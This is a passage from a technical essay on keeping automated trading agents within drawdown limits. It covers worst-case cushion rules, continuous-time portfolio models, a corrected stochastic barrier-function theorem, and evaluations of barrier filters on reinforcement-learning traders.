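With several assets, the permitted positions depend on which returns the support set allows to occur together. Suppose a stock and a bond have three possible joint returns: the stock falls 10% while the bond gains 4%, the stock falls 2% while the bond falls 5%, or both gain 1%. An agent that holds equal amounts of each loses at most 7% of the amount in each asset, so a cushion of 10 permits about 143 of each. In their version for several stocks, Hsieh and Barmish assumed that all the worst returns can happen on the same day. Under that assumption, the possible loss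 is 15% and the agent may hold only about 67 of each. The larger positions are safe only if the stock and the bond never have their worst returns on the same day. If they did, the agent would lose about 21, more than twice its cushion.

Hsieh models costs as a fixed proportion of each position in every period, as a stand-in for fees and bid–ask spreads. Real costs depend on how much the agent buys or sells, and they tend to rise when many others are selling. The theorem still applies if "costs" means the most the agent could pay, but nobody knows beforehand how much that would be in a panic.

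### Every safe trade is the cushion times a direction

Doubling every position doubles both the worst-case loss and the costs. The safe trades for a cushion of 10 are therefore exactly twice the safe trades for a cushion of 5. Hsieh uses this to write every safe trade as

positions = cushion × γ,

where γ lists the exposure to each asset per unit of cushion, and is itself a safe trade for a cushion of 1. In the example with a worst return of −20% and a best return of +25%, γ can be any number from −4 to 5. The result requires that every portfolio other than cash can lose money under at least one return in the support set. Without that condition, an agent with no cushion left could still trade safely.

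With this rule, a learning agent needs no separate filter. A neural network can output any γ in the permitted range, and the software multiplies it by the cushion before placing the trade. This prevents unsafe trades while keeping every safe trade available to the network.

The factorization also simplifies the search for the best safe policy. Hsieh maximises expected final wealth, assuming for this step that each day's returns are independent of earlier ones. If the account's value and peak both double and the agent doubles its trades, every later value doubles too. The search can therefore replace value and peak with their ratio z, which always lies between 0.9 and 1 under a 10% limit.

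Let J_k(z) be the highest expected final wealth, per unit of the current peak, for an account with ratio z on day k. On the last day, N, there is nothing left to decide, so J_N(z) = z. On earlier days,

J_k(z) = max over γ of E[ w × J_{k+1}(v / w) ].

Here v is the next day's account value and w is the next day's peak, both divided by today's peak. So v equals z plus the cushion times the net return on γ, and w is the larger of 1 and v. A computer works backwards from the last day and, for each z, finds the γ with the highest expectation. Hsieh proves that the resulting policy is the best of those that are safe in this worst-case sense. *Discrete-time portfolio optimization under maximum drawdown constraint with partial information* (De Franco, Nicolle and Pham, 2020) had already reduced a similar problem to the same ratio, for risk-averse investors who must learn the assets' average returns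 as they trade.

An agent that trades once a day needs this calculation. Grossman and Zhou derived a cushion rule in 1993 that maximises long-run growth for an investor who trades continuously. Klass and Nowicki (2005), in *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal*, showed that the rule can fail to maximise that growth when the investor trades only at discrete times.

On the last trading day, expected wealth rises in proportion to the size of any position with a positive expected profit, so a policy that maximises expected wealth takes the largest position the cushion allows. Any return even slightly worse for that position than the worst in the support set then causes a breach.

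### A constant fraction under the same limit

Hsieh compares drawdown modulation with a policy that keeps a constant fraction of wealth in each asset. To stay within the limit on every possible path over N days, such a policy must survive the worst return N times in a row. Its worst-case daily loss, as a share of wealth, can therefore be at most

1 − (1 − D)^(1/N).

For a 10% drawdown limit over 252 days, the policy allows a loss of at most 0.042% of wealth per day. If the asset's worst daily return is −20%, the agent may hold only 0.21% of its wealth in the asset. Under drawdown modulation, an agent whose wealth is at its peak may hold 50%.

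Hsieh proves that the best modulated policy never has a lower expected return than a constant-fraction policy under the same drawdown limit. The modulated policy's expected return is strictly higher over two or more days whenever the constant-fraction policy has a positive expected profit after costs.

The comparison puts the constant fraction at a disadvantage, though, because it assumes 252 consecutive days of 20% losses. Few investors would prepare for such a run, which would leave the asset practically worthless. An owner who accepts a small probability of a breach can let a constant-fraction agent hold far more than 0.21%. The modulated agent stays within its drawdown limit over the same 252 days because it cuts its exposure after each loss.

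### How large a fall to allow for

Everything so far takes the worst return as given, but the owner has to choose it. Ignoring costs, an agent whose exposure is m times its cushion breaches its limit if the asset falls by more than 1/m before the agent can trade again. Choosing a multiple of 5 therefore means assuming that the asset never falls by more than 20% in that time.

The table shows the choice for an agent at its peak of 100 with a 10% drawdown limit. The last two columns give the agent's drawdown if it held the S&P 500 during the one-day falls of 12.0% on 16 March 2020 and 20.5% on 19 October 1987.

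| Assumed worst daily return | Largest exposure | Drawdown after a 12.0% fall | Drawdown after a 20.5% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | 200 | 24.0% | 40.9% |
| −12% | 83 | 10.0% | 17.1% |
| −20% | 50 | 6.0% | 10.2% |
| −100% | 10 | 1.2% | 2.0% |

The last row requires no real assumption about the asset, since an investor who buys a share without borrowing cannot lose more than its price. De Franco and colleagues prove that if price moves have no bound in either direction, the safe portfolios are exactly those with no short positions and a total exposure no larger than the cushion. In the example with an account value of 95, the agent could hold 5 instead of 25. It could not sell short, because a price can rise without limit. This version of the guarantee holds through any gap in prices, but it leaves at least 90% of the account in cash.

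Investment funds have used cushion rules with larger multiples for decades, under the name constant proportion portfolio insurance (CPPI). Balder, Brandl and Mahayni (2005), in *Effectiveness of CPPI Strategies under Discrete–Time Trading*, calculate how often such a fund breaks its floor when prices follow geometric Brownian motion, which allows falls of any size. Their floor is a guaranteed sum that does not follow the peak, but a large enough fall between two trading dates breaks either kind of floor. Periods are independent in this model, so the chance of such a fall in one period compounds over the year.

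At a multiple of 12, a monthly fall of about 8% is enough to breach the limit. For a fund that trades monthly, the probability of a breach within a year is 1.2% if the asset's annual volatility is 10%, and 54% if it is 20%. Trading 48 times a year cuts the 54% to 5.8%. More frequent trading helps this much because prices in this model never jump, so a fund that trades often enough can always sell as prices fall.

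The agent can instead set its assumed worst return at a quantile of the return distribution, as *lCARE* (2020) does for a fund whose floor rises with its value. This permits larger positions but gives up the worst-case guarantee. Returns fall below a 1% quantile on an average of 2.5 trading days a year, and each of those days causes a breach if the agent holds its full exposure. Issuers of guaranteed funds often carry the remaining risk themselves. *Efficient Pricing of CPPI using Markov Operators* (Paulot and Lacroze, 2009) explains that the issuer in effect gives investors a put option, which pays the difference if the fund ends below its guarantee. The owner of a trading agent normally has nobody to pay that difference.

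### The experiment with stocks and bonds

Hsieh tested the 2026 policy on two exchange-traded funds: SPY, which follows the S&P 500, and TLT, which holds long-dated US government bonds. The data are 2,910 pairs of daily returns from January 2015 to July 2026. These pairs form the support set, so the policy assumes that no future day can be worse for its portfolio than the worst of them. Costs are 0.005% of each position per day.

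Hsieh computed the best modulated policy and the best constant fractions for horizons of 21, 63 and 252 trading days, with drawdown limits from 0% to 60% in steps of five percentage points. For every positive limit, the modulated policy's expected return, estimated from 300,000 simulated paths, was higher than the constant-fraction return. Over 21 and 63 days, the best γ was almost the same on every day and at every drawdown, so the simple 2017 rule, with one fixed multiple, already provides the whole improvement at those horizons.

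The simulation draws each day's returns at random from the same 2,910 pairs that define the support set, so by the theorem no simulated path can breach the limit. The experiment compares the returns of two policies that are both safe by construction. It does not estimate how likely a real market is to produce a day outside the support set.

### The chance of a day worse than all 2,910

A short calculation gives that probability for one fixed portfolio direction, such as 60% SPY and 40% TLT. It assumes that the daily returns are exchangeable, meaning that past and future days could be reordered without changing their joint probability. Take the 2,910 past days together with the next 252, which makes 3,162. Exactly one of them is the worst for this portfolio, if there are no ties. Under exchangeability it is equally likely to be any of the 3,162, so the chance that it is one of the next 252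 is

252 / 3162 = 8.0%.

An agent that always holds the largest permitted exposure in this direction breaches its limit if and only if a day is worse than the worst in the sample. Its breach probability over the year is therefore 8%, although the theorem gives zero when the sample is used as its support set. An agent that holds half the permitted exposure breaches only if a day is about twice as bad as the worst in the sample.

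By the same formula, an owner needs 24,948 past days of returns, or 99 years of trading, to reduce the chance that a 252-day year will include a return worse than any in the past data to 1%. With the 60 Tesla returns of 2014, the chance that the next 60 days would include a worse one was 50%. The limit held in that test partly because the agent used only about half of the permitted exposure.

The 8% figure also requires the agent to pick its direction without looking at the sample. An optimiser tends to select portfolios whose worst day in the sample was mild, and for some of them that was luck. Suppose an agent takes its expected returns from a source other than the sample. It chooses the mix of two assets with the highest expected profit that would have been safe on all 2,910 past days, then keeps that mix for the next 252 trading days. At most two days determine the best mix of two assets.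 If the two that determine it for all 3,162 days are among the first 2,910, the best mix stays the same when the later days are included, and none of them causes a breach. The probability of that is (2910 × 2909) / (3162 × 3161), or 84.7%, so the chance of a breach can be as high as about 15%.

In the four months after the sample ended, from August to November 2026, the S&P 500's largest one-day fall was 4.4%, little more than a third of the fall in March 2020. It came on 5 November, which CNA's *Brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* describes as the worst day since April 2025. Four months are a weak test, because under exchangeability the chance of a new worst day in that time is only about 3%.

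Real returns are not exchangeable, because volatility clusters, meaning that large moves tend to follow large moves. The chance of a record fall is therefore below 8% in a calm year and well above 8% in a year that begins in turmoil. Falls beyond the old record also tend to come several at a time.

From 2015 to 2019, about 1,260 trading days, the S&P 500's worst daily fall was 4.1%. With a 10% drawdown limit, an agent that treated this as the worst possible return could have held 2.4 times its account value in the index when the account was at its peak. In 2020 the index fell by more than 4.1% on at least four days, including falls of 7.6%, 9.5% and 12.0% within six trading days in March. If daily returns were exchangeable, the chance that the four worst days of those six years would all occur in 2020 would be about 1 in 1,300.

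## An investor in continuous time with a wealth floor

Drawdown modulation is safe only if the worst return before the next trade is known. Continuous-time finance instead assumes that prices never jump and that the investor can trade at every instant. Returns over a day or a month then have no worst case, but an investor who keeps selling as prices fall is certain never to reach the floor. The model also gives the exact probability of a breach for simpler policies.

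### Geometric Brownian motion and Merton's problem

The usual model of a price S is geometric Brownian motion. Over a very short time dt, the price changes by

dS = S (μ dt + σ dW),

where μ is the expected growth rate and σ is the volatility. The random shock dW is normally distributed with mean zero and variance dt, and is independent of all earlier shocks. If μ is 6% and σ is 16% a year, a typical daily move is about 1%. The return over a fixed period can be arbitrarily close to −100%, but the price passes through every level on the way down.

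In 1969 Robert Merton asked how an investor should divide wealth between such an asset and a bank account that pays a fixed interest rate r. The investor maximises expected utility, where utility measures how much the investor values each level of wealth. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, the answer is the continuous-time Kelly rule, which keeps a constant share of wealth, (μ − r)/σ², in the asset (Nielsen 2013, *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule*). With μ at 6%, σ at 16% and r at zero, that share is 234%, so the investor borrows 134% of their wealth to buy the asset. The calculations below use these values unless stated otherwise.

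### The chance of ever losing 20%

Suppose an investor puts everything into the asset and leaves it there. If μ is greater than σ²/2, the probability that wealth ever falls to a fraction α of its starting value is

α^(2μ/σ² − 1).

If μ is σ²/2 or less, the fall is certain to happen eventually. In the example, the exponent is 3.69, so the chance of ever losing 20% is 0.8 to the power of 3.69, or 44%. Most of the danger comes early, before wealth has had time to grow. The chance is 10.5% within one year and 39% within ten.

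The formula comes from the same power certificate as in repeated betting. Let w be wealth as a multiple of its starting value, and let the danger score be B(w) = (α/w)^k. Over a short time dt, the expected value of B changes by

B × (−kμ + ½k(k + 1)σ²) dt.

The first term comes from growth, which lowers the score. The second comes from the curvature of B. A fall in wealth raises the score by more than an equal rise lowers it, so fluctuations raise the average score. The two terms cancel when k = 2μ/σ² − 1, and Ville's inequality then bounds the breach probability by the starting score, α^k.

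In this model the bound is exact. Because prices are continuous, wealth cannot jump past the floor, so B equals 1 at the moment of a breach. On paths without a breach, wealth grows without limit and B falls to zero. The expected value of B never changes, so the probability of a breach equals the starting value of B.

If an investor continuously keeps a share f of wealth in the asset, that wealth has an expected growth rate of fμ and a volatility of fσ, so the exponent becomes 2μ/(fσ²) − 1.

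| Share of wealth in the asset | Exponent | Chance of ever losing 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 13.6 | 5% |
| 50% | 8.4 | 15% |
| 100% | 3.7 | 44% |
| 234% (Kelly) | 1 | 80% |
| 469% (twice Kelly) | 0 | 100% |

These figures depend heavily on μ, which is hard to estimate. With 25 years of prices, the standard error of the estimate is 16% divided by the square root of 25, or 3.2 percentage points. The fully invested investor's chance of losing 20% is 77% if the true μ is one standard error below 6%, and 25% if it is one standard error above.

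### The Grossman–Zhou rule

Keeping a constant share of wealth in the asset gives no lasting protection against drawdown in this model either, since every drawdown short of 100% happens eventually. *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns* (Grossman and Zhou, 1993) gives the best policy for an investor who must never lose more than a fixed percentage of peak wealth. It assumes constant relative risk aversion, so without a limit the investor would keep the same share in the asset at any level of wealth. With the limit, the best exposure is proportional to the cushion, which is the amount by which current wealth exceeds the floor.

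Drawdown modulation has the same form but sets its multiple from the worst possible return. Here the multiple depends on μ, σ and the investor's risk aversion. For an investor who wants the fastest long-run growth, it is the Kelly fraction, 2.34. With a 10% limit and an account at its peak of 100, the cushion is 10 and the investor holds 23.4 of the asset. If the account falls to 95, the cushion falls to 5 and the investor holds 11.7.

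To see why the cushion never runs out, take a fixed floor first. If exposure is always m times the cushion C, a 1% move in the asset changes the cushion by m%. The cushion therefore follows a geometric Brownian motion of its own, as Balder and colleagues show. Without interest, their formula reduces to

C(t) = C(0) × (S(t)/S(0))^m × exp(−½m(m − 1)σ²t).

All three factors are always positive, whatever μ and σ are, so the cushion cannot reach zero. Suppose the multiple is 5 and the asset falls 20%. If the fall takes a year, 25% of the cushion is left, and if it takes a day of continuous trading, 33% is left. If the asset falls in a single jump, nothing is left, because the investor had no chance to sell on the way down.

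The last factor is the cost of buying after rises and selling after falls. At a multiple of 5, the investor loses 23% of the cushion over a year in which the asset's price ends where it began.

A floor that follows the peak is a limit on drawdown. Cvitanić and Karatzas extended the rule to several assets whose growth rates and volatilities change over time in a known way. *Portfolio optimisation under non-linear drawdown constraints in a semimartingale financial model* (2011) extends it further and obtains the best policy under a drawdown limit by transforming, path by path, the wealth of an imaginary investor who has no limit. For the cushion rule, the imaginary investor always holds m times their whole wealth in the asset. With a 10% limit, the real account's drawdown is always exactly one tenth of the imaginary investor's. When the imaginary investor's wealth is 60% below its peak, the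 real account is 6% below its own. The imaginary investor can come close to losing everything but never does, so the real drawdown never reaches 10%.

The transformation that provides this certainty also reduces the long-run growth rate to a tenth of what it would be without the limit. In the example, the Kelly investor's wealth grows at 7.0% a year in the long run, while the wealth of the investor with a 10% drawdown limit grows at 0.7%.

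As with drawdown modulation, an account just above the floor can get stuck. Nielsen calls this region a "dead zone". A large multiple makes this worse. If the multiple is above 4.69, twice the Kelly fraction, the cushion above a fixed floor tends to zero over time but never reaches it.

Many real limits reset, which shortens the time an account can spend in the dead zone. Nielsen's example is a trading book that must stop for the rest of the month once it has lost 10% since the month began. Far from the reset date, the best policy is close to the cushion rule. With a few days left, the investor needs to cut risk only when the account is very near the stop, because the cushion resets at the start of the next month.

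### Trading at intervals

The argument holds only if the investor trades continuously. If the investor trades only at set times, a price fall of more than 1/m between two trades takes wealth below the floor. In this model, such a fall has the same positive probability in every interval, so a breach is certain over an unlimited horizon.

As trading becomes more frequent, the probability of a breach over a fixed period eventually falls to zero, but Balder and colleagues found that it can rise first. Each trading date restores the exposure to m times the cushion, and each interval between trading dates adds another chance of a large fall. For a fund with a multiple of 18 and an asset volatility of 20%, the probability starts to decline only above about 16 trading dates a year.

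| Trading dates a year | Breach probability over one year | Average shortfall after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 86.9% | 11.8% of the guaranteed sum |
| 24 | 85.9% | 6.5% |
| 48 | 67.7% | 2.4% |
| 96 | 21.3% | 0.8% |

At lower multiples, the model gives a breach a tiny probability because it assumes a normal distribution and prices that never jump. An agent that trades daily with a multiple of 5 breaches its floor only if the asset falls more than 20% in a day. With a volatility of 16%, the chance of that under the model is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁸ per day, yet the S&P 500 fell 20.5% on 19 October 1987. A single jump can break the floor even if the agent trades continuously.

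Control engineers have the same difficulty with machines that act at discrete steps. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, 2025) therefore bounds only the probability of an exit within K steps. Certainty is possible in continuous time, but the condition many researchers used to obtain it was wrong.

### A disputed guarantee of certainty

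Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, adapted control barrier functions to continuous-time systems with random noise. As before, h measures distance from the limit and is zero at the boundary. Clark's condition for what he called a zero control barrier function is that the controller always chooses an action for which

expected rate of change of h ≥ −h.

The expected rate includes a second-order noise term, equal to half the variance of the shocks times the curvature of h, for the same reason that curvature affected the danger score. Clark's theorem stated that a system that always meets this condition stays safe for all time with probability 1.

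Without noise, the theorem is true, because if h never shrinks faster than in proportion to itself, it can approach zero but not reach it. With noise, the condition restricts only the average rate of change of h. For the investor who puts everything into the asset and must not fall below 80% of starting wealth, h is the cushion. Its expected rate of change is μ times wealth, which is positive and therefore above −h at every moment. The theorem then implies that this investor would never breach the floor, but the exact probability of a breach is 44%.

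*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives an even simpler counterexample. A quantity follows Brownian motion, with no trend and no controller, and counts as safe while it is zero or above. If h is the quantity itself, its expected rate of change is zero, which meets the condition whenever h is positive. But a Brownian motion that starts at zero has a one-half probability of being below zero at any later time.

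The mistake in Clark's proof was in an induction. Clark picked a level, split time into alternating stretches with h above and below it, and proved the required inequality for one stretch after another. This covers all of time only if the crossings of the level are spread out. But once a Brownian path reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely many times in any interval that follows, however short. All the crossing times in the proof therefore coincide, and the induction never gets past the first crossing. The paper by So and colleagues lists five papers that had relied on the guarantee.

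### Guarantees that survive

Clark had also proposed a reciprocal barrier function, which rises to infinity at the boundary, as one divided by the cushion does. Its expected rate of increase must stay below a limit that shrinks to zero near the boundary. The original proof used the same faulty induction, but So and colleagues proved by a different method that the system stays safe with probability 1.

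From this result they derived a corrected condition for h:

expected rate of change of h − (variance rate of h)/h ≥ −h² × α(h),

where α is any increasing function that is zero at zero. The new term is the variance divided by h. It becomes very large near the boundary unless the noise dies away.

For an investor with exposure u and cushion h, the condition is uμ − σ²u²/h ≥ −h² × α(h). Near the floor the right-hand side is negligible, and the condition reduces to

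u ≤ (μ/σ²) × h.

The largest exposure the condition allows is the Kelly fraction times the cushion, the same as under the growth-maximising cushion rule. With a cushion of 20, the investor may hold about 47 of the asset, so a fully invested account of 100 fails the condition. The condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, because in continuous time an exposure of any multiple of the cushion is safe.

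A machine usually cannot turn off its noise. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) notes that the control has to be unbounded at the safety boundary, but So and colleagues show that this is not enough. If the noise is constant and the controller pushes back with a force of one over the square root of h, the system still has a positive probability of reaching the boundary, although the force grows without limit near it. The force has to grow at least as fast as a constant divided by h. An investor can meet the condition without such a force, because selling the asset removes the noise.

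Bounds over a finite horizon follow from supermartingales, so they do not depend on the disputed theorem. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, give separate conditions for staying safe with certainty and with a stated probability. These bounds can be very loose. Black, Fainekos and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Under Uncertainty*, simulated a robot that had to stay inside a circle for one second. For two settings of the same type of barrier function, the upper bounds on the probability of leaving the circle were 50.5% and 99.0%, but the robot never left it in 100,000 runs under either setting. The bound can never be lower than the starting danger score, which was 0.5, even if the noise is very weak.

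The newest theory removes some of this looseness. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that if a system is safer than required by some margin, some polynomial certifies its safety. The proof requires the noise to stay above a minimum strength throughout the safe set. The cushion rule violates this requirement by design, because it shrinks the noise in the investor's account to zero at the floor.

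### A filter for Merton's investor

*Stochastic Control Barrier Functions for Economics* (van Wijk, 2023) applied the corrected condition to Merton's problem within weeks of the correction. The investor starts with $550,000, must always keep an emergency fund of $500,000, and invests for 40 years. The bank pays 2% a year. The risky asset has an expected growth rate of 16% and a volatility of 11%, a far better return for its risk than in the earlier example, where growth was 6% and volatility was 16%.

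This investor has an exponential utility function, for which the best dollar amount to hold in the asset depends on the date but not on wealth. It is the same for someone with $550,000 as for someone with $5 million. That amount can be far too much when wealth is near the floor, so van Wijk adds a safety filter. At each step, a solver looks for the exposure that meets the corrected condition and is closest to the one the investor chose.

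Van Wijk measures distance from the limit as h = x² − x_min², where x is wealth and x_min is the emergency fund. With u for exposure, r for the bank's rate and μ for the asset's growth rate, the expected rate of change of h is

2x(rx + (μ − r)u) + σ²u².

The last part is the second-order noise term, which appears because h is curved. The variance rate of h is (2xσu)². Both contain the square of the exposure, so the filter needs a nonlinear solver. The solver took 0.7 milliseconds per step on average.

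Van Wijk simulated 1,000 investors in steps of 0.1 years. After 15 years, each investor made a large purchase that cut the account to 10% above the floor. In the one run van Wijk describes in detail, the filter reduced the investor's exposure at the start and again after the purchase, and the account ended above $4 million.

Wealth was above the floor at 99.978% of the time steps across all runs. With 1,000 runs of 400 steps each, about 88 of the 400,000 steps were in breach. The breach probability depends instead on how many runs contained at least one of those steps. That share could be anything from well under 1% to 8.8%, whereas it would be zero under the theorem behind the filter.

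Above the floor, some exposure always meets the condition. With everything in the bank, the variance is zero and wealth grows at 2%, which meets the condition at any distance from the floor. The theorem also holds from any starting point above the floor, however close. Van Wijk attributes the breaches to accounts that started too close to the floor or withdrew too much, so that the solver sometimes found no suitable exposure. If the solver found nothing, it missed a solution, and a filter that fell back on the bank account in those cases would have stayed within the condition.

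The time steps are the other likely cause. The condition assumes continuous trading, but the simulated investor adjusts the position only every five weeks. At a wealth of $550,000, the condition allows an exposure of up to $647,000, or 13 times the cushion. With that exposure, a fall of 7.7% before the next adjustment breaks the floor, and a fall that large has about a 0.4% chance of happening within five weeks in van Wijk's market. If the investor traded daily, the same fall would have to happen in one day, which would be a move of 11 standard deviations.

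Once wealth is below the floor, the condition as written no longer protects the investor. Because h is then negative, the variance term changes sign and favours a larger position. A filter that applied the formula unchanged would let the investor hold any amount of the asset.

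## Barrier filters on reinforcement-learning traders

A reinforcement-learning trader follows a neural network, whereas the investors in Merton's problem follow formulas that a mathematician can analyse. Researchers have tried to make such traders safe by placing barrier filters between the network and the market. Three published systems differ in what their barriers measure, and none has a proof that bounds drawdown in a real market.

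Reinforcement learning trains a trading policy by having it trade repeatedly on recorded or simulated prices. On each simulated day, the policy, a neural network, receives prices, indicators and its current holdings, and outputs a trade. The reward is usually the percentage change in account value after costs. A second network, called the critic, learns to predict future rewards. When a trade earns more than the critic predicted, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make similar trades more likely; when it earns less, the algorithm makes them less likely. This produces a policy with a high average reward on the training prices, but it can still have a few ruinous days. A filter corrects trades both during and after training, so the policy also learns from the corrected trades.

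### A cap on estimated volatility

Li, Huang and Tam (2023), in *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Barrier Functions for Adaptive Risk Management*, built what they believe to be the first system of this kind for finance. Their barrier is the portfolio's daily volatility cap minus its estimated volatility, which they calculate mainly from the past 21 days of returns. The filter allows this difference to shrink by at most 30% a day. Volatility is the square root of a quadratic function of the portfolio weights, so the correction requires a second-order cone program, which is slightly more general than a quadratic program and also quick to solve.

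A cap on volatility does not limit losses. A portfolio that loses 0.2% every day has zero volatility, but after 126 trading days it is 22% below its peak. Li and colleagues' derivation shows only that a standard solver can handle the constraint. They prove nothing about losses, and they warn that their method is not an absolute control on risk.

Two tests ran the system on the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, with trading costs and slippage, and compared it with nine other strategies. One covered the rising market of 2019, and the other covered January 2021 to October 2022, which included a long decline. The table shows average results over ten training runs. TD3 is the learning algorithm that trained the agent, and its results in the table are without the controller.

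| Strategy | Annual return, 2019 | Maximum drawdown, 2019 | Annual return, 2021–22 | Maximum drawdown, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 20.2% | 22.6% | −6.6% | 25.8% |
| TD3 alone | 15.7% | 27.7% | −24.3% | 53.4% |
| Constant weights | 12.1% | 17.1% | −24.6% | 50.9% |

The difference in return in 2019 means little, because annual returns varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points for the full system and 19 for TD3. The reduction in drawdown by half in 2021–22 is much larger than the variation between runs. However, all ten runs used the same price history, so the variation between them reflects randomness in training but not in the market.

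The learned policy may also have contributed little. The controller looks for the adjustment with the highest expected profit, using a moving average to predict each stock's price, rather than for the safe portfolio closest to the agent's proposal. The constraints apply only to the final portfolio, and the proposal only adds a constant to the expected profit, so the controller chooses the same portfolio whatever the agent proposes. The system then mixes this portfolio with the agent's. In the 2021–22 test, the controller's share was at least 80%. When Li and colleagues raised it to 100%, the annual loss was 6.7% and the maximum drawdown 25.6%, almost the same as for the full system. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a moving-average strategy with a volatility cap than for a filter on a learned policy.

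The system also tightens the cap when recent returns are poor. Without that feature, a controller with full control had a maximum drawdown of 48.9%.

### Barriers around an options hedger

A firm that has sold options owes its customers more when prices move against it, so it hedges with positions that gain when that happens. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) trains an agent to hedge S&P 500 options with contracts on the index and on the VIX, which measures the volatility that option prices imply. The agent minimises its average loss in the worst 10% of cases at first, and the share then narrows to 2.5%.

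A quadratic program then corrects each proposed trade. It minimises a quadratic function, here essentially the squared distance from the proposal, under constraints that limit the trade. If u₀ is the proposed trade and u the corrected one, the program minimises

½(u − u₀)ᵀH(u − u₀) + cᵀu + ρ × (sum of the slacks ζᵢ),

where H sets how distance is measured, c represents trading costs and ρ is a large penalty. For each barrier hᵢ, the trade must satisfy

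hᵢ(predicted next state) ≥ α hᵢ(present state) − ζᵢ.

The slack ζᵢ is the amount by which the trade falls short of the barrier condition. Other constraints keep the hedge close to its target, cap the size of trades and how fast they change, and require each trade to agree with a set of signals about its expected benefit.

Zhang proves that the account stays in the safe set if the error in predicting the next state never exceeds a known bound w̄. Suppose h changes by at most L per unit change in the state. If h at the predicted state is at least αh + Lw̄, then h at the actual next state is at least αh, which is not negative. The proof requires zero slack and the margin Lw̄. The program above omits this margin, so even with zero slack it guarantees safety only if the market moves exactly as predicted. With the margin, the guarantee is worst-case, and w̄ plays the role of the support set.

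The barriers can represent many business rules, such as caps on leverage and short selling. Zhang's examples include a drawdown limit minus the current drawdown, but he lists drawdown barriers with proofs as future work.

In simulated markets, the trained agent had smaller losses in the worst 1–3% of outcomes than a baseline that used only the quadratic program, and their typical results were similar. Zhang shows this with profit-and-loss curves and does not list drawdown among his performance measures. He also trained a version that kept the filter but maximised average profit, and it did not systematically reduce the worst losses. The improvement therefore seems to come from what the agent was trained to minimise, while the filter enforces the business rules. Zhang reports no violations of these rules whenever the program had a zero-slack solution, which follows largely from how he defines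 the program.

### A barrier on drawdown

*Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Orra, Choudhary and Thakur, 2026) presents BRaG, the stock trader whose barrier is closest to an owner's loss limit. BRaG first learns to imitate a weighted average of five trading strategies, with more weight on those that earned more per unit of volatility. The average is a Wasserstein barycenter, which blends the strategies' behaviour instead of pooling their trades. Reinforcement learning on actual returns then refines the policy.

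The barrier h is the drawdown limit minus the current drawdown. To predict it a day ahead, the filter assumes that each stock will return

μ − κσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its daily returns over the past 20 days and κ is 1. The filter allows a trade if h after this predicted return is at least 0.9 times its present value. Otherwise, a quadratic program finds the nearest trade that meets the condition. It measures distance in numbers of shares, so it mainly cuts holdings with a high price per share and a large predicted loss.

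Orra and colleagues trained the system on daily prices from 2010 to 2023 and tested it on prices from January 2024 to September 2025. They used 30 stocks in each of four markets, with trading costs of 0.1%, and compared the system with 16 alternatives, including the market index, simple trading rules and other learning agents. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Market | BRaG's total return | BRaG's maximum drawdown | Index's total return | Index's maximum drawdown |
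|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Dow) | 54.0% | 18.0% | 22.8% | 16.4% |
| United Kingdom | 64.2% | 11.4% | 20.4% | 13.4% |
| India | 34.1% | 15.2% | 11.8% | 15.0% |
| Taiwan | 106.8% | 28.4% | 43.3% | 28.7% |

BRaG had the highest return in every market, but its drawdowns were close to those of the index. The clearest evidence for the filter comes from the Dow stocks, where Orra and colleagues also tested BRaG without it. Without the filter, BRaG earned almost as much (53.0%), but its maximum drawdown was 25.9% instead of 18.0%.

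These are measurements, and the paper contains no theorem about drawdown. It doesn't state which loss limit applied in the main tests. In a separate experiment on the Dow stocks, Orra and colleagues tried limits from 5% to 20%. The average maximum drawdown in Taiwan was 28.4%, so the account broke its limit if any of these applied there too.

### A prediction instead of a worst case

BRaG's filter resembles drawdown modulation, but it replaces the worst possible return with μ − κσ, which is only an estimate of a bad day. Even if μ and σ were known exactly, the return could be worse. Cantelli's inequality gives the highest possible probability of that:

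P(return ≤ μ − κσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + κ²).

To prove it, let Y be the shortfall, μ minus the return, which has mean zero and variance σ². For any positive number c, if Y is at least κσ, then (Y + c)² is at least (κσ + c)². The expected value of (Y + c)² is σ² + c², so by Markov's inequality the probability that Y is at least κσ is at most (σ² + c²) / (κσ + c)². Setting c = σ/κ minimizes this bound and gives the formula.

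For κ = 2 the bound is 20%, and some distributions reach it. One example is a return that is two standard deviations below its mean with probability 0.2 and half a standard deviation above it with probability 0.8, which has the required mean and variance. For BRaG's κ of 1, the bound is 50%. Normally distributed returns would be worse than the prediction on 16% of trading days, or about 40 days a year.

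The filter is somewhat more cautious for a diversified portfolio, because it assumes every stock has a bad day at once. For 30 equally volatile stocks with pairwise correlations of 0.3, a one-standard-deviation loss on every stock is a loss of about 1.8 standard deviations for an equally weighted portfolio, and the bound drops from 50% to 24%. This advantage disappears when all the stocks fall together.

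Cantelli's inequality also assumes that the mean and variance are correct for the next day. Twenty days of prices give poor estimates of both and don't reflect the next day's news. On 7 April 2025, the first trading day in Taiwan after the United States announced new tariffs, the Taiwanese index fell 9.7%. After a calm month with a daily volatility of 1%, BRaG's formula would have predicted a loss of about 1%.

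A return worse than predicted does not have to breach the limit, because the predicted loss may use up only a tenth of the cushion. For a portfolio with a mean daily return of 0.05% and a standard deviation of 1%, the predicted loss is 0.95%, and the condition becomes

exposure ≤ 0.1 × cushion / 0.0095 = 10.5 × cushion.

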